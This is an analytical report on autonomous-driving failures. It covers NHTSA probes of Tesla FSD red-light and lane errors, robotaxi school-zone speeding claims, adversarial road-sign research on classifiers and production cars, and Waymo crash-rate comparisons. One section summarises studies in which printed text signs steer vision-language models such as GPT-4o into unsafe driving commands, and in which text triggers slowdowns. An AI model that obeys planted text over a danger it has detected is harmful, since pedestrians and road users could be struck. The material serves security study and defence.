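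A broader recall in February 2023 covered 362,758 cars whose software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely or exceed speed limits (Fortune, 2023). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* states that some manoeuvres "could potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" but gives no cause. NHTSA's 2025 investigation of traffic violations by FSD again included errors in turn-only lanes, so the repair evidently did not eliminate them.

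### The 58 incidents of October 2025

NHTSA opened that investigation on 7 October 2025. Its opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 incidents. Fourteen involved a crash or fire, and ten of the incidents injured a total of 23 people. The agency knew of no deaths.

| What the car allegedly did | Owner complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
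|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light, did not stay stopped at one or misread it | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered opposing lanes or tried to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports appear in more than one row. In all six red-light crash reports, the Tesla entered the junction on red and then collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes injured someone. The complaints are weaker evidence because owners wrote them and NHTSA had not yet checked them against vehicle data.

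### Matching a traffic light to a lane

At a junction with signals, the software has to find the lights, determine what each one shows and work out which apply to the car's lane. The last step can fail even if the others succeed. Suppose a car is waiting to go straight at a red light while the lane to its left has a green arrow. If the software assigns the arrow to the car's own lane, the car will drive into the path of oncoming traffic turning left.

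From 60 metres away, two traffic lights hung 3.5 metres apart are only about 3 degrees apart in the camera's view. On a curved approach, the light for one lane can appear to hang over another. A green light at the next junction may also be visible just behind the red one. A detailed map helps a lot because it can store which light controls which lane, but this information can become outdated if the city changes the junction.

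NHTSA's filing hints at more than one kind of error. Some owners said FSD failed to detect the signal's state accurately or displayed the wrong one, which suggests a perception error. But some cars apparently stopped completely and then entered the junction on red, so they had probably detected the red light. The filing does not establish whether they then lost track of the light, matched a neighbouring green one to their own lane, or moved off for a reason unrelated to the signal, such as a gap in traffic.

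Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA, which had consulted the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, took this as a sign that the problem might be repeatable. The inference is reasonable. The United States has very roughly 300,000 junctions with signals, so if 25 red-light incidents were scattered among them at random, the chance that any two shared a junction would be about 25 × 24 ÷ 2 ÷ 300,000, or 0.1%. Busy junctions and owners who drive the same route every day make a coincidence more likely, but something about the layout in Joppa is a better explanation.

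NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address the issue at the Joppa junction, but the filing does not describe what Tesla did. A map correction would fix the problem in Joppa but not at other junctions with a similar layout.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for details that would distinguish these errors. For each crash, Tesla had to report how the software classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether it did so correctly, whether its perception conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. NHTSA also asked about conflicts between what the system displays and what it plans. Because FSD is largely end-to-end, a red light on the screen does not prove that the software used it to choose the car's path.

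### How much time the driver has

Because FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law. NHTSA therefore focused on whether the car's unexpected actions leave the driver enough time to supervise. Some owners said they had no warning of what the car was about to do.

A car approaching a red light at 45 mph must start braking about 67 metres from the line to stop comfortably, at 3 m/s². A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 55 metres. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake on its own therefore has only about 12 metres, or 0.6 seconds, to notice that it has not and start reacting.

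The driver has more room to intervene when the car pulls away from a standstill. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² and the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, it travels less than 3 metres before stopping, which is usually short of the crossing traffic. But a driver who has been sitting at a red light may be looking elsewhere and take longer to react.

Better warnings would solve only part of the problem. If the software mistakes a red light for green, it detects no violation and gives no warning. A display of the planned path could help in that case by showing the driver early that the car was going to continue, but the driver would have to look at the screen instead of the junction.

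Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene, according to Ott in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. That argument addresses who is responsible but not whether the driver could have intervened in time, which NHTSA asked Tesla about for every crash.

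### A slow investigation and redacted crash reports

By 3 December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44 in October, along with 14 crash reports and four media reports. Ott compares the 62 complaints with October's total of 58 incidents, which also included crash and media reports. Publicity about the investigation may account for some of the increase in complaints.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week before the deadline, the company said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Many of the records, which came from a keyword search, were unrelated to traffic violations. After further delays, NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its accounts of the crashes.

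La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still treated the red-light review as ongoing in October 2026. Tesla does not appear to have filed a recall for the problem by then.

A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, aged 82. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, but it is not clear whether the system was Autopilot or FSD. This matters because Autopilot's basic functions leave stop signs to the driver, whereas FSD is supposed to stop.

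Tesla's crash reports seldom settle such questions because the company redacts the narrative, the software version and the entry on whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem in November.

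Tesla publishes the miles driven per collision with FSD engaged and compares them with a national average. These figures do not count red lights run without a collision, or collisions that the driver prevented by braking. They therefore measure the combined performance of FSD and an attentive driver, and provide little evidence of how the car would perform alone.

### The Austin robotaxis

Tesla began relying on its cars to drive themselves in Austin. Its paid robotaxi service opened there on 22 June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The service avoided bad weather and complex junctions, but videos soon appeared to show cars exceeding the speed limit and one using the wrong lane.

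NHTSA contacted Tesla the next day. Profit's *Tesla under review after robotaxi seen in wrong lane* (2025) reported that Tesla wanted its answers to earlier safety questions about the service kept confidential. NHTSA sent more questions on 1 July, and Tesla answered them in meetings. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that no public version of those answers was available. Outsiders therefore have the videos but no explanation of what the software had detected.

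Electrek (2026) reported that on 22 January 2026 Tesla began offering rides without supervision, using the same underlying software that NHTSA was investigating for traffic violations. The investigation covers only the versions that Tesla labels "Supervised" or "Beta". By February the Austin fleet had been in at least 14 reported incidents, but Tesla had redacted every description, so outsiders cannot tell whether a traffic light or sign played a part.

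### The school-zone petition

On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs (a Tesla model without a steering wheel or pedals). NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists one complaint and three social media reports, with no crashes or injuries.

There is less evidence that Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones than some coverage suggests. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) lists four incidents, three of which are videos. The fourth may be the petition itself, in which case all four came from one person. NHTSA has not opened a defect investigation and has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Estados Unidos investiga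 si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (Infobae, 2026).

The alleged fault is plausible because a school-zone limit is harder to apply than an ordinary one. The number on the sign counts only under some condition, which varies from place to place:

- **Set hours.** The software has to read small print below the number, and it may need the school's calendar to know whether today is a school day.
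- **Flashing lights.** A typical beacon flashes about once a second and is dark for up to half of each cycle. A single image may show it unlit, so the software has to watch it for more than a second.
- **Children present.** The software has to detect children and then decide which ones count. A child on the pavement probably does, but one behind a playground fence may not.

The car also has to retain the limit until the zone ends. A stored map can supply the zone's boundaries and usual hours, but it can't show that the school has switched on a beacon for an unscheduled early closing.

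If the software slowed the car whenever it could not determine whether a school-zone limit applied, each needless slowdown would add only around 19 seconds, since a 400-metre zone takes about 45 seconds at 20 mph and 26 seconds at 35 mph. A car travelling through an active zone at 35 mph has about three times the kinetic energy it would have at 20 mph. A gradual slowdown near a school rarely causes a crash, so there is little reason to accept many missed school-zone limits.

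A robotaxi that speeds past a school may have failed to read the sign, failed to determine that the limit was active, or planned to exceed a limit it had identified. The last explanation is worth checking in Tesla's case. Infobae reported that in October 2025, days after NHTSA opened its traffic-violation investigation, Tesla released an FSD profile called "Mad Max" that ignores speed limits when a driver selects it. In a robotaxi, nobody in the car selects the profile or takes responsibility for that choice.

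Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that tests in Belgium and Denmark found that Tesla's system could have trouble reading and following speed limits and road signs. It adds that Tesla, which is seeking wider approval in Europe, has promised that its cars will not exceed limits by more than 10%. Keeping that promise depends on the software having the correct limit.

### Whether more sensors would have helped

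Critics often blame Tesla's failures on its decision to rely on cameras alone. Rivals such as Waymo also use lidar and radar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long argued that people drive by sight, so cameras and good enough software should suffice. He has also argued that extra sensors cause a new problem when their readings conflict.

This dispute matters less for failures at signs and signals than either side tends to suggest, because lidar and radar cannot tell red from green or read the hours on a school sign.

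| Failure | What lidar or radar would add | What might help more |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling through a stop sign | A second check for people and cars nearby | Removing the setting |
| Misreading a signal's colour | Nothing about the colour, but possibly earlier detection of crossing cars | Better cameras, or data sent by the signal |
| Matching a signal to the wrong lane | Little | A map that links signals to lanes |
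| Entering opposing lanes | The shape of kerbs and medians, and the speed of oncoming cars | A map with lane directions |
| Speeding in a school zone | Almost nothing | Stored hours, and a low speed when unsure |

Waymo's cars have all three kinds of sensor and a detailed map, but still drove past school buses with extended stop arms. Extra sensors would seldom prevent a violation, though they might prevent some of the collisions that follow, since a car that has wrongly entered a junction could brake sooner for crossing traffic.

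The case against relying on cameras alone is stronger for obstacles in darkness, glare or fog, as in NHTSA's separate investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility. According to Dagens PS, Musk himself said that cameras have trouble with small animals on dark roads, although he said this after Waymo's lidar-equipped cars had hit pets.

Individual crashes rarely show whether lidar would have helped. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, marked with cones and flares, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said FSD was on and he had been asleep. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active or that the cameras had trouble detecting the closure. If the car's data show that the software detected the cones and drove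 on, lidar would probably have made little difference.

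## Altered road signs: experiments from 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, researchers have altered road signs to test whether traffic sign recognition would miss or misread them. The early results drew wide press attention because the alterations looked like graffiti that a human driver would ignore. Most experiments tested a sign-reading model on its own rather than a whole car. When researchers later tried the leading attacks on cars sold to the public, nearly all the attacks failed. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the stop signs and traffic lights that Tesla's cars ran.

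### How stickers change a classifier's output

A classifier takes a picture and outputs one label, such as "stop sign". It computes the label from the pixel values, so researchers can search for a small change in those values that produces a different label. They can change any pixel in a digital image, but on a road they can change only the sign, and the change must still produce a different label after it is printed and viewed by a moving camera in shifting light.

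Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these limits into the search. They looked for the change δ that minimises this sum:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ]

- ‖M·δ‖ is the size of the change. The mask M confines it to chosen patches of the sign, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes.
- NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the pattern needs colours that a printer can't reproduce.
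- J measures how far the output of the classifier f is from y*, the wrong label that the attacker wants. Tᵢ shifts and tilts the pattern to match the sign's position in photograph xᵢ.
- E is the average over many photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. Some of the variation is real and some is computer-generated.

The average makes the attack work outdoors. A pattern designed for a single photograph may depend on fine detail that disappears when the camera moves a few metres, because the sign then covers a different number of pixels at a different angle. Averaging favours a pattern that works fairly well from most positions over one that works perfectly from only one. A car would probably also combine several video frames before acting, so an attacker needs to fool the classifier in most of them.

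The researchers tested altered stop signs on two classifiers they had trained, one on American signs and one mainly on German signs. For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car, approached the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier output the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

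| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with a faint pattern over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 67% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Both classifiers recognised unaltered stop signs almost perfectly, so the stickers caused the errors. The graffiti stickers failed to cause an error five times, all at 10 feet or less, where a car should already have almost stopped.

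But the researchers had full access to the classifiers and cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label only 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, although at least 90% of the labels were still wrong. A car's software must first find the sign in the scene without human help.

### The objection that detectors are harder to fool

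In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that altered signs would seldom fool a moving car's detector, the software that finds and labels objects in a whole scene. An alteration might work at one distance, but the car would detect the sign from others, and a simple majority vote over the camera frames would correct the error.

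Researchers tested three attack methods on the object detector YOLO by printing altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographing them. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. From 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%, so the alteration had almost no effect. The researchers also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO detected the altered signs about as well as the unaltered prints, except in two frames where it labelled one a sports ball.

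The result at 1.5 metres is weaker evidence for the attack than it appears, because YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance. The three methods designed each pattern for a single image, without averaging over viewing conditions. Lu and colleagues recognised this limitation and asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most positions.

According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), *Robust Physical-World Attacks* and work by Athalye and colleagues soon showed that this was possible for classifiers. Lu's group replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which reported that Eykholt's signs did not fool the detectors YOLO or Faster R-CNN. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and the imprecision of that box should disrupt a pattern designed for a neat crop. The group wrote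 that there was "currently no evidence" of patterns that could survive this.

Two months later, three members of the same group fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical signs, but only by making large changes (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then adapted their earlier method to attack object detectors. The version of YOLO they attacked divides an image into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes in each, 1,805 in all. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the probability of "stop sign" below the detection threshold in every box, so the adapted method minimised the highest of these. It also varied the sign's size and position in the scene. Outdoors, YOLO missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with a poster and 63.5% with stickers. The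 same poster hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of frames, although the researchers had not designed it for that detector.

This work showed that altered physical signs could fool detectors, but not that they could fool a car. YOLO still found the sign in more than a quarter of the outdoor frames, which might be enough for a car to stop. The attack worked from up to 30 feet (9 metres) away, but a car at 30 mph needs about 30 metres to brake comfortably. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles as an open question.

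### Tape on a 35 mph sign

Researchers soon tried altered signs on production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. A test by the security company McAfee became much better known.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work on a camera system from Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary that supplies many carmakers. McAfee first designed stickers that fooled its own webcam-based classifier, then tried them on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, where the stickers worked almost immediately. The researchers then removed stickers one by one and found that a single two-inch strip of black tape on the "3" made the car read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. Many people who saw the sign did not notice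 the tape.

The misreading could also change the car's speed. If the driver double-tapped a lever, Tesla's cruise control could adopt the limit the camera had read. In McAfee's test, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

The tape is a simpler alteration than Eykholt's stickers, since it makes a 3 look more like an 8. A plausibility check could have caught the error, because hardly any American road has an 85 mph limit and a jump of 50 mph between signs is suspicious. A stored map of speed limits would also have contradicted the reading.

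The test applied to a narrow range of hardware. Fortune (2020) noted that both cars had Mobileye's EyeQ3 system and that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. The acceleration seemed possible only with the first version of the cruise-control feature. Newer Teslas did not appear to read speed-limit signs at that time.

Mobileye told McAfee that more recent versions of its system handled such signs correctly. McAfee could not reproduce the error on a 2020 vehicle with the latest version, but called its testing "very limited". Neither Mobileye nor Tesla had plans to fix the existing cars. Tesla did not respond to a request for comment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*.

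### Attacks on four production cars

A vulnerability in one car's camera is weak evidence about other cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports the broadest test so far. The researchers borrowed or rented four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not disclose which four they tested or which results belong to which car.

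An attacker normally can't inspect the software in a production car, so the usual approach is to design a pattern against a publicly available model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the car's model. Wang and colleagues tested the three methods that had transferred to other models in physical tests: Eykholt's 2018 detector attack, a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 method by Jia and colleagues. They used each method against two public models, which gave six altered versions of each sign. All six were meant to keep the car from detecting the sign.

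None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Against the models they were designed for, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the published results), 84.5% (60.5%) and 98.7% (98.8%). The attacks' later failures were therefore probably not due to errors in rebuilding them.

The researchers put the signs on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. They ran each combination three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed-limit sign.

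| Car | Sign | Car retains a detected sign | Successful attack combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Jia's method had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and its designers had also used it to fool one production car of an undisclosed model, but it failed on all four of these cars.

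The two successful attacks, one using Eykholt's method and one using Zhao's, worked in all three runs. The car was more vulnerable to them than the academic models in the original papers, where these methods had transferred only 18.9% and 46.1% of the time. The average therefore understates the risk to owners of that car, since anyone who found the right pattern could make it miss stop signs reliably, at least in conditions like those on the roof. Wang and colleagues reported the result to the car's maker.

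An attack that works 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing three runs in a row, so some of the 28 failed combinations might occasionally succeed. But all 84 runs of those combinations failed, which makes frequent success across these cars very unlikely.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because they counted the sales of all five brands but tested only four, and assumed that every model of a brand has the same system. If the untested brand was Toyota, the share falls to about 19% even with that assumption.

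### What changes when a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues also found that some cars kept a sign in memory after it had disappeared from view. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking would usually have dropped the sign within three seconds, but these cars apparently stored its type and location until they had passed that spot.

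With this design, the car stores a sign after one successful detection. An attacker therefore has to fool the car during the entire approach to hide a real sign, but only once to make it detect a fake one.

Suppose the car has *m* chances to store a sign as it approaches, and the attack fools the model with probability *f* at each one. If the chances are independent:

- Probability of hiding a real sign: *f* ᵐ
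- Probability of creating a fake sign: 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

With *f* at 50% and five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%. Earlier researchers usually averaged the success rate over all frames, which would give 50% for both. In Wang and colleagues' full formula, *f* can vary with distance and *m* = *d* ÷ (*vt*), where *d* is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to store a detection.

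They applied the formula to new outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks, each tested on the kind of model it was designed for.

| Method | Average share of frames in which the model missed the sign | Estimated success against a car with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt, 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao, 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia, 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Average success rates can mislead, as with Jia's method, which hid the sign in 74.5% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres. A car with sign memory would almost certainly store the sign at the closer range. Wang and colleagues tried the attacks on six other models. Accounting for sign memory lowered the average success rate from 39.1% to 12.6%, closer to the 6.67% they had measured on the cars.

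Sign memory probably only partly explains why the attacks failed on the cars. Car C1 had no such memory, yet all six attacks on its stop-sign function failed. Both successful attacks were on C2, which had it. Differences between the public models and the cars' own software may matter just as much.

The formula may also overstate the protection. It treats each chance as independent, but successive frames show the same sign in nearly the same light, so an attack that works at one moment will often work at the next. If the result were the same throughout an approach, an attack with *f* at 50% would hide the sign half the time, not 3%. The tests on the cars fit this pattern, since every combination either always worked or always failed.

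Speed also affects how well a hiding attack works. A car that can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but about two at 30 mph. If an attack blocks each attempt 80% of the time, the formula gives a 5% probability that the sign stays hidden at the lower speed and 61% at the higher one. The rooftop test may therefore have underestimated how well hiding attacks work on a road. Wang and colleagues drove slowly for safety and don't discuss this effect.

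Fake signs may be the greater risk for cars with sign memory. Zhao and colleagues had designed both a hiding attack and a fake sign, and by the older measure the hiding attack looked about three times as effective. With memory included, the fake sign succeeds an estimated 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. Against unfamiliar models, the estimates are 64.2% and 12.4%. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars, so these figures remain calculations.

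The same memory helps in ordinary driving, for example when a lorry hides a stop sign that the car has already detected. A similar memory for an officer's hand signals might have prevented Waymo's collision of May 2026. But remembering detections also makes false ones last longer.

The harm from either error depends on how the car uses the sign. Wang and colleagues checked only what appeared on the display, and a driver watching the road can still see the stop sign. A robotaxi has no such driver and would have to rely mainly on its stored map to catch the error.

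### Written commands and vision-language models

A conventional sign-recognition system matches what it detects to a fixed list of signs, so a board with "Proceed" written on it has no effect. A vision-language model, such as the one Waymo trained for unusual scenes, can interpret any text in view. In principle, this should help with written notices at roadworks, like the ramp-closure signs that Waymo's cars missed in Phoenix, but it could also let a stranger influence the car by showing it written instructions.

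*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used an image generator to make stop signs with individual features missing and showed the images to 100 people. When the text was missing, people recognised only 19% of the images as stop signs, while conventional sign-reading models depended on the text much less. A conventional model could therefore accept something as a stop sign when few people would.

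Vision-language models can have the opposite problem and rely too much on text. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, describes an early case in which the model CLIP identified objects by the handwritten labels researchers stuck on them, whatever the objects looked like. It also cites a benchmark in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%. A later method, SceneTAP, chose wording and positions for text that looked natural in a scene, and misled leading models in both physical settings and digital images.

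*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) extended the attacks from wrong descriptions to wrong driving commands. A language model proposed short phrases for a sign, and an optimiser selected the phrase and colours that most often made the target model issue the attacker's chosen command. The attacker could query the target model and knew its operator's instructions, but could not inspect the model itself. The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL, an open model.

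For the driving test, the researchers digitally added the sign to recorded street images from a public dataset. In a typical scene, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car and the correct command was to brake. The researchers then tested printed signs on a small robotic car with another one blocking its path. They did not test a full-size car. The table shows how often the model issued the attacker's command.

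| Test | Model | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded street images, digital sign | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Recorded street images, digital sign | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robotic car, printed sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robotic car, printed sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic car, printed sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| Robotic car, printed sign to the side | InternVL | 17% | 42% |

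GPT-4o was more vulnerable, which the researchers attribute to its better reading of text. Even without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's command for a third of the street images, an error rate too high for driving, so the sign explains only part of its 51%.

In one test with the robotic car, GPT-4o's explanation listed the obstacle and the risk of a collision. GPT-4o still directed the car forward because the sign suggested "it is safe to move forward", giving the sign's text more weight than the danger it had identified. A similar error occurred in Austin, where a Waymo car drove past a school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

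These results don't carry over directly to production vehicles. Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models without training them for driving, and had no safeguard beyond the model's command. If Waymo's onboard validation layer works as the company describes, it should stop the car from driving into a detected pedestrian, regardless of any sign. It would help less with a false instruction that is legal and looks safe, such as a detour into a dead end.

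Ignoring all unfamiliar text would stop the attack, but the car would also ignore a road worker's handwritten board. A car on a public street also cannot verify everyone who might legitimately hold up a sign. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. That is sensible, but it relies on the same judgement that failed in their experiment. A fixed rule that the car must brake for a person ahead, regardless of any text, would be easier to test.

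Text could also cause harm by slowing a model down. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words in a scene that make a robot's model reason for longer than it should. Even a correct decision might then come too late, since a car at 30 mph travels 13 metres every second.

### Worn, hidden and foreign signs

Software can misread signs even without an attacker. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another paper on fooling detectors, includes photographs of real stop signs that a detector misread, although people would almost certainly have understood them. Some were in another language, some had graffiti or stickers on them, and others were partly covered by weather. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the photographs don't show how often such errors happen.

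Distance alone can make a detector miss a sign. In 2017, Lu and colleagues took ordinary photographs of stop signs from a car, and YOLO detected the sign in only 30% of them, largely because many of the signs were far away. Newer systems do much better. All four cars in Wang and colleagues' study recognised every unaltered sign, but those signs were clean and were tested in full sunlight with no traffic.

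Software can read a sign correctly but follow it when it doesn't apply to the car. A speed limit for an exit ramp can be visible from the main road, and in some European countries lorries carry a round speed sticker on the back that looks like a road sign. These errors are hard to distinguish from misreadings if a test records only the car's speed.

Ordinary errors could easily outnumber those caused by tampering. Suppose a system misreads one unaltered sign in 1,000, and attackers have altered one sign in 100,000 so that the system always misreads it. Ordinary errors would then be 100 times as common. However, an attacker can choose a dangerous junction, and the altered sign may mislead every car with the same software until someone removes it.

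*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers had overstated the importance of attacks on stop signs. Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing and false signs anyway. The paper adds that making a system more resistant to tiny alterations may not be justified if it makes the system worse at reading ordinary signs.

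The argument is persuasive for most vandalism but weaker for alterations that people don't notice. Human drivers will soon report a missing stop sign, but they may pass a sign with a strip of tape on it for months while the software in some cars misreads it. Such a sign might also appeal to someone with a grudge against a particular company, because it would affect only those cars.

### Whether an altered sign has caused a crash

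The published findings on the Uber, Tesla, Cruise, Xiaomi and Waymo failures between 2016 and 2026 include no crash attributed to a deliberately altered sign. No one was hurt in McAfee's test, and the company described its work as "highly academic" and not a serious risk to motorists at the time.

Such a crash may have happened without being recognized. To identify one, investigators would have to examine the sign as well as the car, preferably before anyone cleaned or replaced the sign, and they might not suspect stickers designed to look like graffiti. They would then need the car's camera images and software to test whether the alteration caused the misreading. In a car with driver assistance, they would also have to find out why the driver, who could still read the sign, did not act.

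## What crash rates and road testing can show

A list of failures doesn't show how often they happen. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about as far as 300 people drive in their lifetimes. Human drivers would also hit a fair number of gates and poles in that many miles. The best argument in Waymo's favour is that its cars injure people far less often than human drivers would over the same distance.

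### Waymo's published rates

On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its own crash data come from the reports it files with NHTSA, and the human rates come from police records and state estimates of miles driven.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of humans | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
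|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in charts. The crash counts and intervals above were calculated from Waymo's published rates, assuming the human rate is exact.

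The counts include every such crash in which a Waymo car made contact while driving, whoever was at fault. To make the comparison fairer, Waymo restricted the human data to passenger vehicles on surface streets and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It did not adjust the other two outcomes for underreporting, which probably favours the human drivers.

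Waymo's largest improvement over human drivers is at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. It had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. It had 88 of these, compared with an expected 169. The published table does not separate crashes where the robotaxi ran into another car from those where another car ran into it.

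Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered 7.14 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. In the 2025 study, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers did, with a 95% confidence interval of 87 to 99%. No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for humans.

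### Checks from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and non-crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met that standard, and 64 of those crashes involved a driverless Waymo.

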